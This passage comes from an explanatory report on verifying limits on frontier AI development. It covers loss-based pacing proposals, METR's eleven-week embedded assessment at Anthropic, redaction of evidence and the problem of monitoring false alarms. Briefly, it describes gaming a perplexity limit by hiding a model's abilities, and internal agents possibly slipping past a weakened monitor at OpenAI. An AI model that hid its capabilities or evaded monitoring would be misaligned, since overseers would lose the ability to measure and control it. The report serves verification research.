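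Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Testing loss doesn't require a laboratory or novice participants, and the result is a number. Unlike a compute threshold, loss also reflects improvements in algorithms. If a company finds a way to train a stronger base model on the same chips, its loss will usually fall.

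Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures. The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of ability into one number.

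| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same | 140 |

An agreement not to train models below a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. The same comparison doesn't work between OpenAI and Anthropic models, because each company measures loss on its own code.

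Kaplan also objects that, under a limit, companies could change the measured loss by setting up the training or formatting the test differently. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two are closer to the danger but much harder to measure than loss.

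*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game a perplexity limit. The company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite and it would look harmless. An auditor would spot that trick easily. To catch subtler ones, auditors would need access to some of the lab's most valuable secrets, because they would have to read the training code and data and perhaps retrain the model to recover abilities that the company had hidden.

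Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep discovering better training methods under the limit without using them on a large model. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, a company could use those methods to catch up quickly. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the time left to respond shrank in much the same way. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance, since the parties could correct its faults later. They would much prefer a limit that also restricted the search for new methods, although inspectors would find research ideas even harder to monitor than training runs.

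Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Outsiders learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, because the company included them in its published curve. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Nobody has publicly tried the chip-based methods on a frontier lab, but in 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried something close to an inspection. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. At 40 hours a week each, that is roughly 1,100 hours, a little over half the hours of routine inspection that a two-reactor nuclear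 site receives in a year. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models.

METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anyone enforcing a limit on self-improving AI would need to know this. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish was the AECI score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

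METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, so an inspector who watched only compute would have missed the speed-up. Someone who tested only public models might have missed it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from released models could be read as a single jump on an otherwise steady trend, but the results from internal models rule this out.

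Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report that METR read put the central estimate just below 2 but called a higher figure plausible. Using one of the report's indicators, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a law had set a limit at 2, a court would have had to decide the case on an estimate of 1.97 from inspectors who were themselves unsure.

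According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that had most informed the conclusions. Anthropic explained that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

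That explanation is believable, and it makes the problem harder to solve. Coe and Vaynman found that states refuse inspectors who would see too much, and a lab has similar reasons to refuse them. Data showing how fast Anthropic is improving could also help a competitor improve. Money was a minor obstacle to verification here compared with the risk of exposing secrets.

The kind of rule determines who has to see the evidence. A government regulator could read everything in confidence, as bank examiners do. In a pact between rival labs, each lab would have to trust METR's assessment of the others, and METR thinks the public already has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Rival states would be unlikely to accept a redacted report from an organisation based in one of them.

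Answering some questions reveals fewer secrets than answering others. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR states that, apart from a few exceptions it marked, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how a company controls its agents presumably helps competitors less than evidence about how it trains better models. A limit on how agents behave might therefore be easier to check than a limit on research progress, even inside the same lab.

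An inspector also has to keep the labs' secrets safe. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers refer to unreleased models by codenames, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR has already attracted attackers. In March 2026 somebody stole a key that gave access to public models, and in May somebody probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but treated both as near misses. An organisation that held every leading lab's secrets would be a far more attractive target.

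### Inspectors by invitation

Anthropic is turning such visits into a standing arrangement. *Embedded evaluators* have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. They could notice a breach of a capability limit before the model is released or escapes, which few other outsiders could do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun working this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

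Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but somebody still has to pay them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and admits that no settled system of funding exists. There are also no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Accenture's main business is helping companies and governments use AI, so a public quarrel with a leading developer could cost it other business as well as the evaluation contract.

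American nuclear inspectors have similar access by law, whereas METR was at Anthropic by invitation. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. A government inspectorate would have to guard against the same conflict.

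An evaluator inside a lab also depends on the lab's own records. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research, during a three-week exercise at OpenAI, found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but METR hasn't verified this. Evaluators who had relied on that system's logs could have missed the agents that avoided it.

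A law could fix some of these weaknesses by giving evaluators the guaranteed entry and secure funding that nuclear inspectors have. Evaluators still wouldn't have a reliable test for dangerous abilities, but they would see how hard the lab had tried to find them. Outsiders can't judge that from a published score.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, who drew lessons for AI from the test ban, argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. For example, a more sensitive seismometer detects smaller explosions but also smaller earthquakes, which become about ten times as common with each step down in magnitude. A better network can therefore catch more cheating and still leave governments with more suspicious events to argue about. Power meters and chip registers would probably produce false alarms too, such as when a sensor breaks or somebody records a job wrongly.

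The formula for restraint with false alarms shows how this could end an agreement. In the running example, the chance that a breach ends restraint has to be at least 0.375 + 2.5*q*, where *q* is the chance of a false alarm in each period. Suppose the parties start with a 45% chance of catching a breach and a 1% chance of a false alarm. They need at least a 40% chance of catching a breach, so the agreement holds. New sensors then raise the chance of catching a breach to 60%, but they also raise the chance of a false alarm to 10%. The parties now need at least 62.5%, so the agreement fails even though the sensors catch more breaches.

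Monitoring can also reveal frightening progress. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment led many readers to expect powerful AI sooner. A government that learned a foreign lab was closer to powerful AI than it had thought might want a treaty more urgently, or might decide it had to race. Not knowing about such progress can keep an agreement stable for a while, but it also makes cheating harder to detect.

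Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful and think effective verification could encourage governments to reach agreements, as it has in the past. Baker and colleagues add that a severe enough scare can lead even rivals to cooperate quickly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, but perhaps only if they can check on each other. On this view, verification research should start before governments want a treaty, because most of the tools take years to build.

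Suppose inspectors can follow up each alarm and clear four out of five false ones. The rate of false alarms that end the agreement then falls from 10% to 2%, and the parties need only a 42.5% chance of catching a breach. The new sensors, with a 60% chance of catching one, would be good enough. But a lab or a state reveals the most during follow-up visits, so the sensors help only if inspectors can settle a suspicion without learning much else, as they did when they told Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons they emitted.
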